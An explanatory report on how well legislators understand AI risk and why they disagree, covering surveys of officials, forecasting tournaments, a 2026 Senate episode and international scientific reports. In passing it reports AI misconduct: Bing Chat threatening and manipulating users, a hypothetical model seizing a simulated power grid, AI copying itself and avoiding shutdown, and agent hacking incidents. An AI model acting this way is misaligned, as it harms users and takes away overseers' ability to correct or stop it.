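Comparing the documents shows that their definitions conflict. There is less evidence that readers are confused, but there is some. The California report came out in draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. Bommasani and colleagues report that some commenters could not tell "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" apart, while others appreciated the fine distinctions. Several wanted definitions of "incident" and "harm" in the section on reporting accidents, and some were unsure what the draft meant by "evidence-based policy".

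These commenters chose to respond to a long technical document, and most came from universities, companies and campaign groups, so busy legislators might well be more confused. But the published summary does not give the number of people who raised each complaint, and someone who asks for a clearer definition has not necessarily misunderstood the term.

There is much weaker evidence that unclear terms have caused policies to fail. Lasser-Chere and colleagues discuss Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users and professed love for a journalist in 2023. Microsoft said that long conversations could make the model "confused", and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that this human-sounding word drew attention away from other technical fixes, such as software that detects when the model's output starts to drift. But they concede that the limit made technical sense anyway,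 and that they cannot show that different words would have led to different decisions.

Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from billions of images and argued that its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from the database. The company could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute these different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, even though the case looks like a dispute about where a model ends and a system begins.

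A fairer test would be to brief similar groups of legislators with different definitions and compare their decisions. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. For now, expert judgement may be the best guide to how much the problem matters. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective steps for AI security, but did not include it among the ten most important.

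## How much do decision-makers know about AI?

A clear definition helps only officials who know enough about AI to apply it. Several surveys give some idea of how many do, although most ask people to rate their own knowledge. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed, a survey of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls local officials, drew a fresh random sample each time, but those who responded may differ from those who did not.

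Just over half of the officials surveyed said they would not "feel adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position (the paper gives both 52 and 54 per cent), and 30 per cent said they would. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The typical municipality in the sample had about 5,000 residents, so learning about other subjects may have been a reasonable priority for many of these officials.

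Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two waves, and among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 per cent. Yet their views on specific policies hardly changed, and Hatz and colleagues saw no sign that the surge of attention to AI had made the officials more confident or better prepared. It seems officials can become keener to regulate a technology without feeling that they understand it better.

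National legislators were not much more confident. In May 2023, YouGov polled 108 British MPs for Appraise, an AI policy network. Only 23 per cent felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Only 6 per cent thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, as UK Tech News reported in *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The poll predates the 2024 election, which replaced about half of the House of Commons.

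### More recent surveys

*Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (Axios, 2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered in March 2026. Most used AI in their work, but 38 per cent were undecided about whether the government should use it more. When asked who should regulate AI, 73 per cent of Democrats chose the federal government and 7 per cent chose the states. The percentages are consistent with a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 7 per cent would be one person. Undecided legislators are not necessarily uninformed, since someone who knows the subject well may find the arguments evenly balanced.

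*AI use surges among policymakers* (Axios, 2026) reports a much larger survey, of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Washington. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, and 27 per cent said it informed their views on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. These figures measure use rather than knowledge. An aide who uses a chatbot to summarise bills every morning may not know how developers test it for dangerous abilities.

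Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed specialists for *AI and the Future of National Security*. They invited 350 people and received 111 responses between April and July 2026. Most respondents had worked for the US government, and 85 per cent dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. When asked what the national security community failed to understand about AI, they broadly agreed that it underestimated the pace of progress and lacked in-house technical expertise. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. But another thought that leaders overestimated what AI could do now and underestimated the difficulty of building it into military equipment.

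These are insiders' opinions of their colleagues, and the sample was not representative. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and acknowledge that people with a particular interest in AI risk may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the project.

None of these surveys tested knowledge, and confidence can be a poor guide to it. In a survey published in 2012, the Royal Statistical Society asked 97 British MPs for the probability of two heads from two coin tosses. About three-quarters said they felt confident with numbers, but only 40 per cent gave the right answer, which is one in four. A similar test on AI could ask whether a model's developers can read its goals directly from its code, which they can't. The results might show that some confident officials know less than some who said they felt unprepared.

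### Who has the expertise

A few members of the US Congress know the technology well. Bill Foster of Illinois was one of the first scientists to apply neural networks to particle physics, according to *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post on lawmakers' views. Others depend more on their aides, who bring them information, draft bills and recommend positions. Kirshenbaum (2024), in *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*, argues that studies of how science reaches policymakers have largely overlooked these aides.

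Congress has about 12,000 aides, with an average age of 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). That is roughly 22 for each member, but those 22 have to cover every subject that Congress deals with. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that aides tell him their boss "wants to do something on AI" and that they have no other instructions.

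Congressional committees are supposed to provide deeper knowledge, but they have 33 per cent fewer staff than in 1994, and Congress's research agencies have 39 per cent fewer, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*. Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* argues that the changes of that period moved expertise from committees and ordinary members towards the House leadership. Congress has since rebuilt some of its expertise, and the technology team at its audit office has grown from 49 people to more than 100.

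Senior congressional staff have noticed the shortage, though their views may be improving. In 2016, 81 per cent of them called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had, according to *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023). On a similar question, the share who were very satisfied rose from 12 per cent in 2022 to 32 per cent in 2023, according to The Fulcrum. It is hard to know how much of this improvement was real, because only 138 of the more than 2,700 senior staffers invited to the 2023 survey took part, or about 5 per cent, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024). The question also covered expertise on all subjects, so staff could be more satisfied overall and still have nobody to ask about AI.

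The differences between US states are larger. The National Conference of State Legislatures has put the average staff at about 1,250 for a full-time legislature and about 160 for a part-time one. Specialist committees are still rare. Arizona's House created one of the country's first standing committees on AI in January 2026, according to *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter on technology in state government.

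Legislatures with more staff seem to produce more bills, but the number of bills is weak evidence of how well their sponsors understood AI. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* counted 223 bills on how public bodies use AI. About a fifth came from New York and California, which both have full-time legislatures but are also two of the largest states. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, yet in 2024 it passed one of the first state laws on generative AI.

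### Rich and poor countries

The surveys above all come from the United States and Britain, so they can't show how much officials in poorer countries know. Figures on participation are easier to find. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Officials from those 118 countries missed meetings where they could have learned from other governments and explained which risks mattered in their own countries.

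Aaronson and Moreno (2025) found in *Lost in Translation* that public consultations on AI policy drew 510 comments in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. That is roughly 19 comments per million people in Australia, 1.4 in Colombia and 1 in the much richer United States. The range of people who replied may matter more. Academics sent 42 of Colombia's 73 comments and civil society groups sent three, so officials there heard little from people outside universities and business. The three consultations covered different topics, and none measured what officials already knew.

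### How uneven knowledge could affect priorities

Outside AI, there is good evidence that legislators who know little about a subject often follow colleagues who know more. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed members of the US House in 1969 about their recent votes and found that fellow members and constituents influenced them most. Adam Zelizer later ran two field experiments in a state legislature, which showed that giving policy information to some members could also affect their colleagues' positions. If the same is true for AI, a handful of members could set the priorities of a whole chamber.

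This is only useful if legislators follow the right people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that officials choose their advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology, when they could listen to impartial experts. Two parties that each trust their own specialist might then list different AI risks, even if no other member of either party had studied the subject.

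Busy offices may also rely on whoever offers to help. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in one recent year, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them, though not all of this concerned AI. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap left by a lack of independent advice. The specialists Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed also worried about this, and one warned that it could let companies shape policy "in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". Campaign groups such as ControlAI also offer help, and encourage lawmakers to take AI risk more seriously. The lobbying figures show who is trying to influence legislators, but not whether the lobbying changed how legislators ranked the risks.

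People who are new to a subject may also concentrate on harms they already recognise. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. A third feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces use lethal force, according to an article on the Office of Rep. Min's website, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The first two concerns are new versions of old problems, data leaks and sexual abuse, but the third is not, so the members did not focus only on familiar harms.

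State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, mostly on practical matters such as protecting consumers and children (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*). This is consistent with legislators preferring to address familiar harms, but they would also write such bills if they understood AI perfectly, because people already harmed can ask their representatives for help.

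Finally, an official without technical training may be unable to judge between experts who disagree. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, say that most policymakers can't tell whether a new AI technology is safe and so have to depend on expert opinion, though they offer no survey to support this. The specialists surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues disagreed widely about the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median answer was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. A senator who consulted two of them could easily hear from one that this was unlikely and from the other that it was more likely than not. She might then believe whichever had the better title or belonged to her party, but these figures don't show how legislators choose.

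### Do legislators need to be experts?

Legislators aren't expected to understand every subject they vote on. Kevin Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that representatives are supposed to come from different backgrounds. A legislature can divide the work, with a few members studying each subject and the rest taking their advice. Both US parties respect and use bodies such as Congress's audit office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*, so members who distrust each other can still consult the same source.

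Simple signals can sometimes replace detailed knowledge. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing proposals to reform car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed Los Angeles voters as they left the polls. He found that people who knew little about the proposals, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like people who knew the details. A legislator could use the same shortcut on an AI bill by asking which companies and campaign groups support it.

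In later work with Mathew McCubbins, Lupia argued that it makes sense to trust someone else's advice only if the listener believes that the adviser knows the subject and either shares the listener's goals or would face consequences for misleading them. In AI it can be hard to find somebody who meets both conditions. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but also makes money from the chip sales that Congress wants to regulate. Its position is still informative, because legislators know what it stands to gain. An AI developer's request for strict safety rules is harder to interpret. The company may fear its own technology, or it may hope that the rules will burden smaller rivals, and a legislator who can't tell which learns little from its support.

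Signals are also less useful when they all come from the same source. Suppose five colleagues each have a 70 per cent chance of judging an AI bill correctly. If they reach their views independently, a legislator who follows the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if all five are repeating a single briefing that has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the legislator will be right only 70 per cent of the time. The two situations look the same to the legislator, who sees trusted colleagues agreeing in both. A shared briefing is the more likely explanation when independent experts are scarce and a few organisations do most of the briefing.

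Even good signals mainly help with questions that somebody has already raised. A member who has to vote on a bill can look to a trusted colleague, but no vote comes up on a risk that nobody in the legislature has noticed. None of the 18 state committee reports described earlier warned about AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, so legislators who relied on those reports would not have known to ask about that risk.

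## Would policymakers agree if they all had the same information?

Policymakers with the same facts may still set different priorities, even if they all reason perfectly. Many people who brief them hope the facts will bring agreement, but simple arithmetic shows why they may not.

Suppose two legislators, Ruiz and Park, are considering the risk that somebody will use AI to black out several US states within ten years. Park puts it at 1 per cent and Ruiz at 30 per cent. Both then attend a briefing about a safety test in which an AI model took over a simulated power grid. They agree that this result is five times as likely if the blackout is coming as if it isn't.

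Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each multiplies their odds by five. Park's odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5 per cent. Ruiz's go from 30:70 to 150:70, or about 68 per cent. Although they accept the same evidence and agree on its strength, the gap between their estimates grows from 29 percentage points to 63.

| Equally strong, independent findings | Park | Ruiz | Gap in points |
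|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| One | 5% | 68% | 63 |
| Two | 20% | 91% | 71 |
| Three | 56% | 98% | 42 |
| Four | 86% | 99.6% | 13 |

Enough evidence eventually brings Ruiz and Park together, but here it takes four strong, independent findings. Four reports about the same test would count as one. Reassuring evidence would narrow the gap much sooner. A single finding that is five times more likely if the blackout is not coming would lower Ruiz's estimate to 8 per cent and Park's to 0.2 per cent.

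The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates cannot disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on group decisions, calls the assumption of the same starting probabilities problematic. Legislators may not know that their starting points differ. Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that congressional hearings on AI take for granted that the risks are big enough to matter, but people hardly ever state their starting beliefs.

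### Different values and interests

Two legislators can support the same law even if their estimates of a risk differ. Suppose an inspection law would cost $1 billion and would certainly prevent a blackout that would otherwise do $10 billion of damage. The law is then worth passing if the chance of a blackout without it is above 10 per cent. After seeing one finding, Ruiz supports the law and Park doesn't. After seeing two, both support it, although their estimates are further apart than ever.

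The reverse can happen too. They might both settle on 20 per cent, but Park might expect the law to slow medical research and count that as another $2 billion of harm. Park would then think the law worth passing only above 30 per cent. More evidence about power grids could still change Park's vote, but so could evidence about medical research, which the briefing didn't cover.

Some disagreements would remain no matter how much evidence there was about the risk. A policymaker might object on principle to government inspectors approving software, or might represent a district where a data centre is the largest employer. Policymakers could also disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, which is a common dispute in AI policy.

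### What happened when forecasters argued about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute studied what happens when well-informed people try to persuade each other in a 2022 tournament with 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants estimated threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

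Different starting points can explain why a gap remained, but they don't so easily explain why people barely changed their forecasts. Park's estimate rose almost fivefold after one finding. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for support for what they already believed, because their forecasts about the distant future could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Participants may also have had little to learn because they had already heard most of the arguments.

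In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 were "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

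| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

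Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but differed over how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

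These disagreements rested on different general assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the history of intelligent species, in which the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction. A briefing on the latest safety tests would probably not change either assumption.

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Another strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. It would be worth asking the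 same 22 people again after the agent hacking incidents of 2026.

How divided the groups look depends on the question. Their final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of more than 160, but they are close on severe harm over the next thousand years. A briefer who presented only one of these comparisons could make the same experts seem deeply split or almost unanimous.

Adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together on a disputed question, have changed more minds in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent of the scholars it covered reported that their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and most of the others said it was complicated. The AI project may have been an unusually hard case, since the institute chose people because they strongly disagreed.

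### Can a track record settle the argument?

Policymakers could decide which side to trust by comparing their past predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks both groups' predictions against the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by late 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than specialists. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for specialists.

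This favours the specialists on the speed of AI progress. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple rule predicting no change. Someone could be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people, because that depends on its goals and how society responds.

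### Newcomers and experts

Most legislators haven't spent years thinking about AI risk, so they may be easier to persuade than professional forecasters. An event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some evidence of this. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares matched answers from 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

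Of the 15 people who had already heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups arrived with similar views, but hearing the same talk pushed them slightly apart, and by the end people who knew less about the subject tended to think the risk was higher. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, after little more than an hour.

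The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. Ten experts are also too few to show how experts in general would respond. The results are most relevant to campaign briefings, such as ControlAI's in Britain, where the legislators are often newcomers and the speaker has a definite view.

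Expertise in AI doesn't necessarily include knowledge of AI safety. In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 AI researchers and engineers rated their familiarity with several AI safety ideas. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. (The abstract mistakenly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it.) A senator who consults a distinguished machine-learning professor might therefore be talking to someone who has never studied the argument in question.

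People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety in the first place. The links between familiarity and opinion were also mostly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that view.

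Field also tested whether reading changes minds, by randomly assigning participants one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people completed the five-minute exercise, and about one in ten of those invited had responded to the survey, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from longer reading.

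### How politicians treat unwelcome evidence

Ruiz and Park agreed about how strong the evidence was, but real politicians often judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) expected politicians to resist evidence that contradicted their attitudes, but to resist less as the evidence accumulated. They ran randomised survey experiments that asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures comparing public and private providers of services such as schools.

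The politicians misread figures that conflicted with their attitudes, and more evidence made the problem worse. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, write in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that those given more evidence "double down". Voters behaved in much the same way, according to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*. Later work by Christensen and Moynihan, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians resisted attempts to correct this bias more than the public did.

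In the worked example, this would happen if Park decided the simulated power grid was unrealistic and ignored the test. Park would stay at 1 per cent while Ruiz rose to 68. A longer briefing book might not help, since it would also give Park more details to object to.

These experiments measured immediate reactions to a few figures. Dahlmann and Petersen think that clear evidence eventually changes political attitudes, because politicians lose credibility if they deny it for years. That is less reassuring for AI, because the technology might change faster than politicians' attitudes. But public versus private services is an old dispute between left and right, and many legislators have no comparable loyalty on AI, so the bias may be weaker there.

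### How AI became partisan in US states

American state legislators were mostly not divided by party on AI in late 2021 and early 2022, according to a survey reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized* by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff. Of the 7,355 legislators emailed, 129 responded, from 44 states. Nearly two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than easy to address.

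The legislators disagreed much more about remedies and particular uses. Among Democrats, 67 per cent favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Half of the Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. These figures are rough because the response rate was about 2 per cent and the sample included only some 43 Democrats. But they suggest legislators can share a general worry about AI and still divide over proposed laws.

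The researchers also studied four state laws. One, a 2019 Idaho bill, originally required developers to show that software for assessing defendants before trial was free of racial bias. Some legislators denied that any such bias existed. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule opening the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Legislators who disagreed about racism could all support transparency. The bail industry had helped draft the bill because the software threatened its business.

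Testimony from academics may have helped Colorado's parties agree on a bill about AI. In 2021 the legislature passed a bill on insurers' use of AI on a party-line vote, after testimony from insurance groups on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. No academics testified. In 2022 six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues think that academics can make agreement across parties easier, and Republicans and Democrats in their survey were similarly willing to consult academics about AI's ethical effects. But insurers had united against the 2021 bill, while police groups disagreed among themselves about the 2022 one, so the academics may not be the reason the second bill won Republican votes.

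Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. Some Democrats may have supported the first law as a step towards stricter rules, while some Republicans may have hoped it would prevent stricter ones.

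### The US Senate in September 2026

Something similar happened faster in Congress in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had just quit his research job at Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. But the senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

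Curi reported that Sanders cited Coxon's post when he invited senators to the private briefing with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra on 16 September. No list of the senators who attended seems to be public. Cirrone reported that Tegmark said after the briefing that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Tegmark was hardly neutral, since he was an invited speaker and wants a federal regulator for AI.

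Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was already promoting a bipartisan House bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into their AI systems. Sanders had announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would propose a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) that OpenAI supported the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

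Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level AI department, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Offenders could face 20 years in prison, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026).

Cruz and Klobuchar had stopped their talks by 29 September, and they told Everett and Gold that no committee would act before the November election. The same day, President Trump and technology executives signed a statement making each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board with access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)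 quotes Warner saying he hadn't met a single member "that doesn't think we need to move".

Cruz blocked the bill, though he said he shared the concerns about safety. He thought it gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Josh Hawley, another Republican, supported mandatory testing before release. If we take these senators at their word, they disagreed mainly about who should regulate AI and how strictly. A briefing comparing possible regulators might have helped more than another one on the dangers.

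### Why one episode can't isolate the effect of a briefing

Neither the stalled talks nor the new bills show whether the briefing worked. Sanders had already announced his bill before the briefing, and the bipartisan talks had already started. Senators were also hearing about Coxon, the hacking incidents and the companies' own proposals, so even a large change in their views that month could have had other causes. The approaching election gave them another reason to delay.

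An attendance list would be only weak evidence of whether the briefing changed minds. Suppose 15 of the 20 senators who attended later supported a safety bill (75 per cent), compared with 30 of the 80 who stayed away (about 38 per cent). Senators who were already worried about AI would be more likely to go to hear Geoffrey Hinton, so this gap could appear even if the briefing changed nobody's mind.

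A better test would be to survey senators privately about their views, then invite a randomly chosen group of offices to the briefing first. If the two groups' views differed a week later, before the second group's briefing, the invitation would be a likely cause. Senators talk to one another, so some of the effect would probably spread to the offices not yet invited and make the briefing look less effective than it was.

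## What do the international scientific reports on AI do, and who uses them?

Two international groups of experts now publish free overviews of AI research for governments. Legislators can use these as a shared starting point instead of relying on individual briefers. One group writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in 2025. Both groups summarize existing research rather than run new experiments, and they don't tell governments what to do.

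### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published two short updates in late 2025, one mainly on what AI can do and the other on safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a permanent home.

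Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The members comment on drafts but do not write them. The UK government also expects them to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries.

A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to the advisory panel and a group of senior researchers, as well as to about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept. Under the rules for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair could pick the writers and make the final decision on the text. Panel members who still objected could ask for a footnote or an appendix recording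 their view.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three groups:

- **Malicious use:** criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on human autonomy

The writers do not rank these eight topics. They dropped several others that the 2025 edition had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Discrimination and privacy were among the most common topics in the frameworks that the AI Risk Repository collected, so an official who read only the 2026 edition would miss two of the best-known AI risks.

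The main text is almost 150 pages long. Busy policymakers will probably read only the page on recent developments and the three-page executive summary, or the longer summary for policymakers that the team published separately.

The 2024 rules required the report to be neutral on policy, and the 2026 edition makes no recommendations. One likely reason is that the nominating governments include China, France, Saudi Arabia and Britain, which regulate AI in very different ways and could hardly agree on a list of remedies. But neutrality is difficult to maintain, because the 2026 edition has about as many pages on managing risks as on the risks themselves, and readers can easily mistake a long description for an endorsement. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the report "highlights practical approaches", such as testing models and setting thresholds for dangerous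 capabilities.

A document can help people agree on the facts without giving recommendations or rankings. Ruiz and Park, the two invented legislators, could accept every sentence in it and still prefer different remedies.

### The United Nations panel

The UN panel began as a recommendation from the UN advisory body, which had found that 118 countries were outside all the main international AI initiatives. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report every year and can add shorter briefs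 on particular themes. Its remit excludes military AI.

Choosing the members proved more controversial than creating the panel. Guterres's 40 nominees came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. When the list reached the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not take part in the vote. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two of the 40 experts are nevertheless American, as many as the rules allow.

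The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. It also lists questions the members could not answer with confidence, such as whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth for whole economies. The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. The report shows signs of haste, such as a disclaimer that calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

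The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced that it would publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is meant to inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

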